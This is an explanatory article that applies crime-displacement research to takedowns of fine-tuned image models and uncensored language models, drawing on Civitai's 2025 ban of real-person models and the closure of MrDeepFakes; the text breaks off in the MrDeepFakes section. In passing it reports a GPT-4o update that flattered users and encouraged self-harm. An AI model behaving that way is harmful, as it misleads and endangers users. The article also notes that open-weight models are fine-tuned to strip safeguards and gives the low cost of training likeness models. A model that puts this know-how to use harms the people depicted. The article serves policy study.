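# Do takedowns of fine-tuned AI models and tools reduce misuse or displace it?

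## What is removed, and how displacement is measured

A takedown is the removal of an AI model, software, a forum or a website by the company that hosts it, one of that company's suppliers, or the state. Takedowns of AI material mostly target tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and language models that users have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. A takedown may reduce the harmful activity, but it may also move it to another site, tool or method. Criminologists call this displacement and have studied it for decades in offences such as burglary and street drug dealing. Most of the evidence on AI takedowns concerns sexual images, which researchers have measured far more than text from altered language models.

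### The models and the tools

An AI model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces in response to a request. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to it. Others release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter on their own computer without the developer seeing what they do with it. The open-weight models that matter most for pictures of real people are Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that Stability AI released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

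Most people who misuse these models start with a published model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples so that it does one narrow thing better. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the harmless example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains the model further on photographs of cows. The altered version is called a fine-tune. If the user trains it on photographs of one actress instead, the result is a real-person model, which reproduces her likeness in whatever scene the user describes.

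Most models of real people are made with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's numbers, which needs a lot of memory. LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on file. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers W, the file supplies two thin grids, U and V, and the layer uses W + UV instead. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a U and V of width 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. This makes it practical for a hobbyist to train a LoRA at home, and the file is small and easy to share. At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" by their uploaders on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, and 80% of them were tagged as LoRAs.

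A face-swap tool puts one person's face onto another person's body in a photograph or video. A nudify tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Nudify tools are often websites or apps, so the customer uploads a picture and never handles a model. Like fine-tuned models, both kinds of tool can produce synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images or video of a real person made by computer without that person's consent.

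For text, the counterpart is the uncensored model. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime, and anyone who has the weights can undo that training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

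People find these files mainly on model hubs, sites where users upload and download models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) studies how three hubs make and enforce rules: Hugging Face, the largest general hub; GitHub, where programmers share code; and Civitai. Besides storing files, hubs offer search, tags, sample pictures, instructions and sometimes a way to try a model in the browser. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or videos because a model is both content and a tool. It can reproduce objectionable material from its training and make new material that its uploader never saw. Moderators can learn little from a model file without running it, so in practice they go by names, tags, descriptions and sample images.

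### Who can take them down

The host can intervene most precisely. It can delete one file, close one account, or change its rules to ban a whole category. It can also restrict a model without deleting it, as Hugging Face considered doing in an early case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a far-right board on the forum 4chan, let the result post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Three days later, according to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive proposed leaving the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it in the browser or deploy it with one click. This would have kept the file available but made it harder to use. The staff eventually blocked access completely.

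Other actors can press the host to act or bypass it. A payment company can refuse to process a site's subscriptions until the site changes its rules. An infrastructure supplier, such as the firm that rents out the servers, can withdraw service and take the whole site offline. Courts and regulators can order a removal, and police can seize equipment or arrest an operator. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate users' uploads to run notice-and-takedown procedures. Actors further from the file tend to have less precise powers. A host can remove a single LoRA, whereas a supplier that cuts off a site also cuts off everything lawful on it.

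### Files, use, images and harm

When people argue about whether takedowns "work", they often conflate four outcomes: how many files remain available, how many people find and use them, how many images those people make, and how many people the images harm. A host that deletes a model directly affects only availability, and only on its own site, while the other three outcomes depend on what users do next.

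Availability is the easiest to measure, since anyone can count the listings on a public hub, but the count can mislead because some files are used far more than others. The figures that Hawkins and colleagues give for the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai add up to about 1.4 million downloads, out of 14.9 million for all 34,439. Roughly 0.3% of the files drew nearly 10% of the downloads. Deleting a hundred popular files could therefore affect use more than deleting thousands of rarely downloaded ones.

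Download counts give only a rough idea of use because they don't show how many people have a model. One enthusiast may download hundreds of models, and another may share a single download with friends. A takedown can affect only people who don't already have the file.

Hubs have no record of how many images a person generates with a model on a home computer. Hawkins and colleagues say that the hubs cannot supply statistics on how much synthetic intimate imagery people generate, and that such statistics are unlikely to exist elsewhere, because the models run on scattered private machines.

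Harm does not rise in proportion to the number of images either. One picture that classmates pass around a school may do more damage than a thousand stored on a stranger's disk. Surveys capture some of this harm. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of US high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. But that figure depends on phones, school culture and police attention as well as the supply of models, so a change in it would be hard to attribute to one removal.

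The effect of a takedown also depends on its target, so a good result for one type of takedown is weak evidence about another. Closing a nudify service that runs on its operator's servers immediately stops image-making there, because the customers never had the model. Closing a forum interrupts the circulation of images, requests and advice, but leaves every model intact. Deleting a LoRA or a face-swap repository (a project's folder of shared code) only makes a file harder to get.

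### Why activity might move, and why it might stop

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, defines displacement as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of a prevention effort. The opposite effect, a diffusion of benefits, is a fall in crime in places or forms that the effort did not target. Displacement need not cancel the gain from prevention. Guerette calls it benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, for instance because there is less of it, and malign when it makes matters worse, perhaps by concentrating the harm on fewer or more vulnerable victims. A shift of image-makers from a big hub to small private groups could be benign or malign, because there might be fewer of them, but those who remained might be more inclined to target people they know.

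The usual theory of when crime moves comes from the rational-choice school. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treat offenders as decision-makers and introduce "choice-structuring properties". These are the features of an offence, such as the skill, time, risk and reward involved, that make it suit one person and put off another. Someone who loses one opportunity will take up a substitute if its properties are similar enough, but will stop if the substitute takes more effort than the reward is worth.

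How much displacement to expect therefore depends on who the offenders are. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the web version of a chapter from Guerette's guide, gives the example of a casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local market and does not travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity. After police closed off streets around a prostitution market in London, researchers learned that many of the women had worked there only because it was an easy way to earn money, and many gave up prostitution. For AI tools, this suggests that a curious teenager may lose interest when the obvious download disappears, a committed hobbyist will search for another, and the operator of a paid nudify service, who has an income to protect, will probably reopen under another name.

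Even motivated people prefer what they know. Criminologists use the term "familiarity decay" for the pattern in which displacement is most likely near the original location and becomes less likely with distance, because unfamiliar places involve more effort and risk. Physical distance doesn't apply online, where the nearest equivalent is probably the new knowledge and skill a person would need. Switching to another hub with the same layout requires little of either. Learning to train a model requires more, though tutorials make it easier.

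Diffusion of benefits can occur through deterrence, when offenders overestimate how far a crackdown reaches and hold back elsewhere too, or through discouragement, when they decide that offending is no longer worth the effort. For example, a user who sees one hub ban real-person models might reasonably guess that others will follow.

### What reviews of crime prevention found

The most cited test of the theory is Guerette and Bowers's (2009) review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They collected 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier without trying to reform the offender, and concluded that displacement is the exception rather than the rule. Many of the evaluations included checks for several forms of displacement, or repeated checks, so there are far more checks than studies.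 The table lists the review's counts for each form, as reproduced by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and what that form might look like after a takedown of AI tools.

| Form | Possible equivalent after a takedown | Checks made | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Users go to another hub or forum | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Offence | Users turn to another kind of abuse | 140 | 36 | 22 |
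| Target | Users make images of different people | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Tactical | Users train a model themselves or switch to a nudify service | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Temporal | Users wait and resume when a re-upload appears | 31 | 11 | 5 |
| All forms | | 572 | 146 | 152 |

Displacement thus appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. These are percentages of checks, not of crime, and a check counted toward the 26% whether it found a little displacement or a lot. Better evidence on the size of displacement comes from a subset of 13 studies with enough data to compare spatial displacement with the original effect. When crime moved in those studies, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

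Older reviews reached similar but less precise conclusions. Eck (1993) found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. Hesseling (1994) found none in 40% of 55 studies and at least some in the rest. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a meta-analysis of interventions in larger areas, found no significant overall displacement and no significant diffusion of benefits.

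CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, published a later count in *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers studies published up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found signs of it, and 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion found it. The 55% is compatible with the 26% because CREST counted whole studies, and a study with several checks counts as positive if any one of them finds displacement. CREST also warns that many of the designs are too weak to show that the intervention caused the movement.

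It is doubtful how far these findings apply to model files. Almost half of the checks in the 2009 review concerned movement between places, usually neighbouring streets. Only 49 of the 572 checks concerned a change of method, which is probably the form of displacement that matters most for AI tools, and CREST found this "tactical displacement" associated with burglary prevention in just two studies. Guerette's guide adds that displacement can be undetectable when offenders move somewhere that yields no data or switch to an offence that victims rarely report. Making images in private fits both descriptions. The reviews do establish that displacement is not inevitable, so anyone who claims that a takedown merely moved the problem needs evidence, as does a host that claims success. Studies of online communities, including those on bans at Reddit and Parler, offer a closer comparison than studies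 of burglary.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a simple statistic for comparing what a measure achieved with what moved. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient in 2003, and Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, applied it to crime around five rebuilt public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. It needs counts from a target area (A), an area to which activity might move (B) and a control area that the measure did not affect (C), each before (0) and after (1):

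WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The denominator is the change in the target relative to the control, which is negative when the intervention succeeds. The numerator is the same comparison for the place where displaced activity might turn up. A positive quotient indicates a diffusion of benefits. A value between 0 and −1 means that some activity moved, but less than the intervention prevented, and a value below −1 means that the increase elsewhere was larger than the reduction in the target. These readings hold only if the target improved relative to the control, because otherwise the denominator is not negative.

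In an invented example, monthly downloads of real-person models fall from 100 to 20 (in thousands) on a hub that bans them and rise from 50 to 90 on a second hub. Downloads of an unrelated type of model, used as the control, stay at 200. The numerator is the second hub's change relative to the control, 90/200 − 50/200 = 0.2, and the denominator is the first hub's, 20/200 − 100/200 = −0.4. The quotient is −0.5, which means that half of the fall was displaced.

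The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a formula for the total net effect, [A0(C1/C0) − A1] + [B0(C1/C0) − B1]. Here it is 80 − 40, or 40 thousand fewer downloads a month across the two hubs.

If the hubs' numbers were the same but the control had grown from 200 to 300 because AI image-making in general was booming, the first hub would have been expected to reach 150 without the ban, and the second 75. The second hub's 90 would be only 15 above its expected level, the quotient would move closer to zero, to about −0.12, and the total net effect would rise to 115. In a field growing this fast, a plain before-and-after comparison can make ordinary growth on a rival site look like displacement, and can hide a real reduction.

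Uncounted activity is a bigger difficulty. If another 30 thousand downloads a month had moved to private chat groups, the quotient would still be −0.5, but the true net reduction would be 10 thousand rather than 40 thousand. The size of B also matters. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a displacement area that is too large can conceal movement, because the relocated crime disappears into the general volume. A few thousand displaced LoRAs would hardly show in the total for Hugging Face, which hosted over 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues examined it. The control should be similar to the target and unaffected by the measure. This is difficult online, because any site similar enough to make a good control is also an obvious place for users to go.

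Cahill cautions that the quotient is descriptive. It has no margin of error, and when the target has barely changed, the denominator is near zero and the result can vary widely. In Milwaukee, some quotients indicated displacement and others did not. The quotient also counts every download equally, so it cannot detect a shift to fewer but more damaging images. Its main use for AI takedowns may be as a checklist, since a claim of reduction or displacement needs an A, a B and a C.

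### What is different about model files

Unlike a stolen car or a seized packet of heroin, a model file can be copied perfectly and almost for free, and the person who shares it still has it. A takedown would have to reach every copy to end the supply. If one copy survives, a single person can re-upload it and restore access for everyone who knows where to look.

A takedown cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. As the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a corrected version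 helps only if the people who hold the old one choose to adopt it. Timing therefore matters, because a hub that removes a file on its first day may act before many copies exist, while removal a year later mainly affects future users.

Some files are also easy to replace. Nobody can retrain a large image generator at home, but a user can remake a deleted LoRA of a well-known person with only a modest set of photographs and an ordinary gaming computer. A user who only wants a fake nude of a particular person may not need a model of that person if a nudify service is still running.

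The case for expecting takedowns to reduce some misuse rests on the difference between people who make models and people who only download them. Without that difference, the facts above would suggest nearly complete displacement. The 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues counted came from just 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 models, while about half had uploaded only one. The models were downloaded 14.9 million times, or more than 5,000 times per uploader. Most of the people who downloaded them had presumably never trained a model, and they relied on the hub's search box, tags, previews and download button. A copy on an obscure server offers none of these. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that removal by GitHub or Hugging Face puts "a significant barrier" in the way of many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can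 still find copies that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. They cite only one source for the barrier and flag it as industry-affiliated, so their judgment is closer to informed opinion than measurement.

A fair objection to the argument from uploaders is that people had little reason to learn to train models while a hub offered them for free, so the number who did may understate how many would after a ban. Some downloaders surely have the skill already, but counting surviving files cannot show how many would bother to use it. If friction works, downloads should fall steeply and stay down while the files survive in some archive. Otherwise, downloads should recover at a new address, or the same people should start training their own models.

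## Counts of models before and after removal

The best-documented takedown of models depicting real people happened in May 2025, when Civitai banned them outright. Two research teams had counted these models on the site a few months earlier, and journalists and a third team later looked for copies elsewhere. Their findings show roughly how many files disappeared and how many reappeared publicly, but much less about how many people kept using the models.

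### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

Before 2025, Civitai let users upload models of real people but prohibited sexual pictures of those people. The rule covered what visitors could see on the site, including the sample images that advertise a model. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, a model with innocuous sample images broke no rule, however people used it after downloading it. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem* (Maiberg, 2025), an article from the technology news site 404 Media, describes online groups whose members linked to Civitai's models, made the sexual images on their own or rented computers, and posted them elsewhere.

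Civitai first tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card transactions for websites. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, along with images of hypnotised people and of guns pointed at someone. Models of real people could stay, but Civitai stopped paying for them and made them harder to find.

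These changes did not satisfy the firm that processed Civitai's card payments. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it was about to lose the service, and the processor left a day before the stated date. Users could no longer pay by card for a membership or for Buzz, the site's currency. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor* explains that users spend Buzz on generating images. Some users asked why Civitai did not go back to its old rules, since the new ones had failed. Civitai replied that other processors would not begin talks without the new rules.

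The ban followed on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied it to every depiction of a real person, famous or private, sexual or not. It also covered fan art of a film character if the picture showed the actor. Civitai said it hoped to restore some of these models once it could verify that the person depicted had consented.

Civitai cited both payments and new laws as reasons for the ban. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, read the announcement as mainly about legal compliance. But only the payments reason came with a deadline. Civitai said it had to complete the removal that week as a requirement for further talks with "specialist payment partners". The laws it mentioned were the European Union's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May. The lawyers Rosenfeld and Myers (2025), in *2025 Take It Down Act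 Seeks To Rein in ... Intimate Images*, explain that the US law targets the publication of intimate images and gives sites that host users' content new duties to take them down. Most of what Civitai deleted was neither an image nor, on its face, intimate, so that law alone probably would not have led to so broad a ban.

How much people could copy depended on how much warning they had. The April rules gave them a month's warning that the site was becoming stricter, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* dates the start of an organised archiving effort on the chat service Discord to early May, before the ban. The ban itself came with almost no warning. Uploaders kept access to their own files for "a short period of time", but everyone else lost access within days. The models were already gone when Maiberg searched the site for an article of 27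 May. A member of the archiving project, which by then had more than 100 people, complained of "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up".

The ban and the loss of card payments came within days of each other, so it is hard to attribute later changes on the site to either one. A fall in visits or uploads during June 2025 could have come from the missing models, from memberships that people could not renew, or from the smaller payments to creators that Civitai expected. Wagner and Cetinic note that visitors from the United Kingdom lost access to the site in late July.

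### What was on the site before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues took their counts of 34,439 models and 14.9 million downloads from Civitai's own records, which outside programs can query. They checked the "Celebrity" tag and found that nearly all the models carrying it were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. The first appeared in November 2022, the month they give for the site's launch. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and users added almost 2,400 models in December 2024.

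Because of that growth, comparing the number of models before and after the ban understates how many the ban kept off Civitai. At December's rate, users would have added nearly 29,000 more in the following year.

The tag "Celebrity" also covers people few would call celebrities. More than a thousand of the models carried a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for the streaming site Twitch and 287 for TikTok. One model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A person with so few followers is less likely than a film star to have lawyers who search for fakes and get them removed.

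To find out whom the models depict, Hawkins and colleagues labeled a smaller set by hand. The set contained 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. From names and descriptions, they judged that about 2,080 were meant to reproduce a real person, and 96% of these depicted women. The share was 97% among the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models. The 96% figure covers only fairly popular models from two families, but there is little reason to think the rest were very different.

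Models intended for sexual use are harder to count. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave out the explicit tags. A few were still explicit, and one wrote in a model's description that the training pictures were pornographic. The tag counts are a minimum for such models, and they don't show how many of the 14.9 million downloads led to a sexual image.

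Wagner and Cetinic collected nearly everything on the site: 231,252 models as of 19 January 2025, and the records of 40,630,560 images that users had posted. They studied how the whole community had changed and found that the share of images rated above "safe for all ages" had risen from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Of the models, 33,804 were add-on files with a "person of interest" flag, which marks a model as reproducing a real individual.

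To identify these people, the researchers then used three language models to infer a person, a country, a gender and up to three professions from each file's name and tags. They kept only cases where at least two models gave the same person and country and all three gave the same gender. That left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the most common group, and pornographic performers were the second most common among the women. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. But this method can recognise only people with a public record. It would miss a model of a classmate or a former partner, even though a fake image may do the most damage locally to such victims.

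The two teams' totals differ by only 635, or less than 2%, but they did not count the same thing. Hawkins and colleagues counted models of any type with the "celebrity" tag, which uploaders choose themselves and which some presumably didn't bother to add or thought did not fit. Wagner and Cetinic counted only add-on files, such as LoRAs, with the separate "person of interest" flag. The second count also came a few weeks later, and uploaders were probably adding well over a thousand real-person models in that time, so the close match is partly luck. Some models must appear in only one of the lists, so the true number was higher than either total.

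Civitai's announcement did not give the number of models it deleted, and neither total is that number. If uploads continued at December's pace until the ban, about 11,000 new models would have brought Hawkins and colleagues' count of 34,439 to about 46,000. Untagged models and the ban's wide definition of a real person would add some more, so 50,000 is a reasonable round estimate.

### The cost of a replacement

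Deleting a file reduces supply for long only if people cannot easily make another. Hawkins and colleagues looked at model descriptions and published tutorials to see what making a LoRA of a person requires. Some of the most popular LoRAs were trained on around 200 photographs, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive but which people buy for games.

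The 15-minute figure is the computing time under good conditions, as advertised by someone who wanted viewers. It excludes collecting the photographs, installing the software and discarding failed attempts, which probably take a beginner much longer. Still, computing power is no real obstacle. At 15 minutes each, retraining 50,000 models would take 12,500 hours, so a hundred people with suitable machines could in principle do it in less than a week. If the supply stayed low after May 2025, it was because few people were willing to do the work or had anywhere convenient to share the result.

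Hawkins and colleagues report that users had tipped the makers of "Celebrity" models almost 1.5 million Buzz in total, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model. Most of these uploaders therefore had no income on Civitai to protect, though some may have earned more elsewhere. Civitai also let users post "bounties", which are paid requests for a particular model or image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes this feature as absent from comparable sites. Uploaders who move their files to an ordinary storage site lose this way of finding customers.

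Some users may not need to replace a removed model. Wagner and Cetinic's list of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai included one, with 363,060 downloads, whose name advertised it for undressing people. It was not a model of a particular person, so a ban on likenesses would not cover it. It had about 2.4% as many downloads as all the "Celebrity" models combined.

### What reappeared on Hugging Face

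In July 2025, about two months after the ban, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the models that Civitai had removed. That is about a tenth of the estimated 50,000 deletions. Users had downloaded the models before Civitai removed them and then reposted them as part of the archiving effort.

The 5,000 re-uploads are a lower bound on the copies that exist, because the count covers one host at one time and leaves out other hubs, private chat groups and the disks of people who downloaded the files. The fraction re-uploaded is less certain than the count because the total number of deletions is an estimate. The 5,000 would be 7% of deletions if Civitai deleted 70,000 models and 14% if it deleted 35,000.

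Hugging Face had hosted few such models before. In their hand-labelled set from the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 real-person models on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. Their search missed models that few people downloaded, so the true number on Hugging Face was higher, but still well below 5,000. Most of the copies therefore added to what Hugging Face already had. An estimated loss of 50,000 files on Civitai and a gain of about 4,800 on Hugging Face give a weighted displacement quotient of roughly −0.1, which is not corrected for growth because neither study has a control. This means that about one file appeared on Hugging Face for every ten that disappeared from Civitai.

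The share of use that moved with them could be much more or much less than a tenth. Downloads before the ban were heavily concentrated on a few models, so the 5,000 copies could satisfy a large part of the old demand if the archivers saved the most popular files first. If they saved whatever they could reach in a hurry, the copies would cover about a tenth of it. Many of the old users may never have found the copies. Civitai had tags and sample pictures to guide them, whereas Wagner and Cetinic describe such models as persisting on Hugging Face in "obscured or fragmented forms". Some users would need a link from someone who already knew where to look.

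Wagner and Cetinic cite the re-uploads as evidence that harmful models can "migrate rather than disappear". The 5,000 re-uploaded models did migrate, but nobody has shown that the rest did. They may be on private disks, circulating in closed groups, or gone. The number of convenient places to put them was also shrinking. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July another image-model hub announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors.

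### Harmful image models on eight hubs

The widest search for copies covers far more than models of real people. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) gathered image models that their makers openly advertise for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict, with data up to 31 May 2026. They derived 99 search terms from the policies of seven hubs and entered them into the search engines of eight sites, which returned 42,906 candidates. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify the text-to-image models that fell into a prohibited category, based on names, tags, descriptions and sample images. There were 23,947 such models, of which 10,678 were on Civitai.

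A model counts as harmful here if any one of the seven policies prohibits or restricts its advertised purpose, even if the hub that hosts it allows that purpose. About 76% of the models were for sexual content, much of it animated, and 38% were for reproducing copyrighted characters, with some overlap. Only 935, or 4%, were for real people's likenesses. When the researchers compared the classifier with human judgments on 500 models, about 12% of its harmful labels were wrong.

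It would be tempting to line up all these counts and read them as a trend.

| Source | Date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Add-on files on Civitai with the flag "person of interest" | 33,804 |
| 404 Media | July 2025 | Deleted Civitai models found on Hugging Face | over 5,000 |
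| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | Models on eight hubs openly advertised for real people's likenesses | 935 |

The count falls by 97% from the first row to the last, but most of that drop could come from the search method. Wang and colleagues searched for words such as "nudify" and "NSFW", whereas most of the old Civitai models had only a person's name and a few harmless tags. The search could also miss a copy on Hugging Face that had no description. The count of 935 suggests that such models are no longer openly displayed in the tens of thousands, but it doesn't measure how many survive under other labels.

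The most quoted result, from Wang and colleagues, is that 40.76% of the harmful models are "mirrored" across hubs. They counted each copy as a separate model, so the figure is the share of entries that are copies of something on another site (9,760 of 23,947), not the share of models that have a backup. Of these copies, 8,318 are on one aggregator, a site that collects details of models from many hubs and links to the files, so all its entries are copies by design. Without the aggregator, 1,442 of the remaining 15,629 entries are copies, or about 9%. Copying between ordinary hubs is therefore fairly common, but the 40.76% is largely the result of including the aggregator.

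The figure for banned models that remain accessible needs a similar correction. The abstract gives it as 11.99% of all the harmful models, but the 997 models counted are 11.99% of the aggregator's 8,318 entries and only 4.2% of the full 23,947. All 997 were originally on Civitai, which banned them.

The figure that matters for displacement is the share of banned models that survive, and neither percentage measures it. Calculating that share requires the total number of harmful models Civitai removed. If Civitai removed 2,000, about half survived on the aggregator, and if it removed 20,000, about one in twenty did. Some of the 997 may not have been banned, since uploaders sometimes delete their own work and the missing page looks much the same.

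The 997 do show that removal by the original host often leaves a working copy available to anyone who knows the aggregator. These copies also depend on relatively few people. The aggregator keeps many of its archived files on Hugging Face, and when Wang and colleagues followed the links from 2,099 of its entries, they found 3,820 files uploaded by 424 accounts. A third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Two held the same 9,982 files, so at least one account holder had evidently made a backup. One host could break thousands of links by deleting a few hundred repositories, but the archive would be easy to repair if the account holders had kept their files.

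### Did developers leave Civitai in April 2025?

Wang and colleagues also report what they call a sudden mass migration. More of the models in their data date from April 2025 than from any other month, and 62% of that month's models are on the aggregator. Of those, 79% are dated 24 April and came from Civitai, which had announced its stricter rules the day before. The published percentages imply at least about 580 entries from that day. The researchers suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers put their models.

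Given the timing, someone likely reacted to the announcement, but it is doubtful that several hundred developers did. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues classify the aggregator's entries as copies made by the platform, not by the models' developers. One operator with a script can index hundreds of models in an afternoon. The spike would look the same if the aggregator had run its first large import that day, or if a volunteer had given it a list.

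Uploads to Civitai support the same conclusion. If developers had left, they should have posted less there, but the number of new harmful models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The developers apparently stayed while someone else copied their work. 404 Media reports that the organised archiving began in May, which conflicts slightly with the dates on the aggregator. Either a separate effort began earlier, or the date on an aggregator entry is not always the date when someone saved the file.

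None of this is direct evidence about the real-person ban, which came four weeks after the spike. The rules of 23 April left real-person models on the site, and only 4% of the models in this data depict real people.

For the same reason, the counts of 451 and 446 are poor evidence that Civitai's rules had no effect. The ban was in force for only the last ten days of May and did not apply to most of the models counted. The counts also seem to include only models that were still on Civitai when the researchers searched it, up to a year later. If users uploaded 700 harmful models in April 2025 and Civitai later deleted 249 of them under the new rules, the count for April would still be 451. A fair test would need a list of uploads recorded at the time, before any deletions.

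### Downloads and images

Counts of files could become evidence about misuse if someone also recorded how often people downloaded the copies. Wang and colleagues report average downloads per model of 23,023 on the aggregator, 1,549 on Civitai and 699 on Hugging Face. Taken literally, these figures would mean that copies are about fifteen times as popular as the models on Civitai, where most of them came from.

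The download averages are hard to take literally. Multiplying them by the number of models gives the aggregator about 191 million downloads, or 92% of the total for all eight sites, although it mostly sends visitors to files stored elsewhere. One model has 19 million downloads and must be an aggregator entry, because all the harmful models on Civitai together have fewer than 17 million. The aggregator most likely repeats download figures from the original hubs, perhaps giving a model's total on the page of each of its versions. The averages also cover each model's whole life, so they do not separate downloads before a removal from downloads after it, and there is no separate average for the 997 models that Civitai had removed.

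The baseline for judging use of the re-uploads on Hugging Face is from late 2024, when people downloaded the site's models of real people about 78,000 times a month, according to Hawkins and colleagues. If the same figure for the second half of 2025 were several times higher, that would be good evidence that users had moved to the re-uploaded copies. If it had barely changed, the copies would look more like an archive that few people use. The published count of re-uploads does not include downloads. Even a repeat of the measurement would be less precise than the original, because Hugging Face counts downloads by repository and many archivers keep hundreds of models in one.

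Downloads are also becoming a less complete measure of use. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models in their study on two companies' paid services, where customers generate images without downloading the model. The companies do not publish how often customers use each model.

Models made to order are also missing from the counts if the maker sends the file directly to the customer. The largest commercial network that Wang and colleagues traced listed 914 completed commissions in a shared document. It dealt mainly in pornography and copyrighted characters. The same arrangement would work for models of private individuals, which nobody is likely to have uploaded to a public hub.

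The images are harder to count than the models. Wagner and Cetinic had records of more than 40 million images, often with the names of the models that produced them, which is as close as anyone has come to measuring what people make with these models. But users had chosen to post all of those images on Civitai, which prohibited sexual images of real people even before the ban. People who made such images kept them or posted them elsewhere, so a study of whether fewer were made after May 2025 would have to look in those other places.

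## A quasi-experiment on the closure of MrDeepFakes

In a February 2026 study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts on three websites before and after the closure of MrDeepFakes, then the largest site for sexual deepfakes. They counted posts in the sections where users share or request sexual fakes of real people, which is a closer measure of misuse than the number of surviving files. Posting rose on all three sites by more than they predicted from their comparison. But other things changed in the same weeks, and they did not subtract the activity that ended at MrDeepFakes.

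### The site and how it closed

MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, after Reddit banned its deepfake community. It combined a video site with a forum where members exchanged advice and commissioned videos from each other. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, recorded its public pages in October and November 2023. They found 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion combined views. The videos depicted about 3,800 named people. The forum had about 611,000 member profiles, but 657 users had uploaded over 95% of the videos.

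The site's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, such as people with more than 100,000 Instagram followers. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Of these, 95.3% were women, and 271 (14%) fell far below the site's threshold. The researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them.

These figures were 18 months old when the site closed. The site had been growing quickly, and public requests for videos had more than tripled since 2021, so it was probably larger by 2025.

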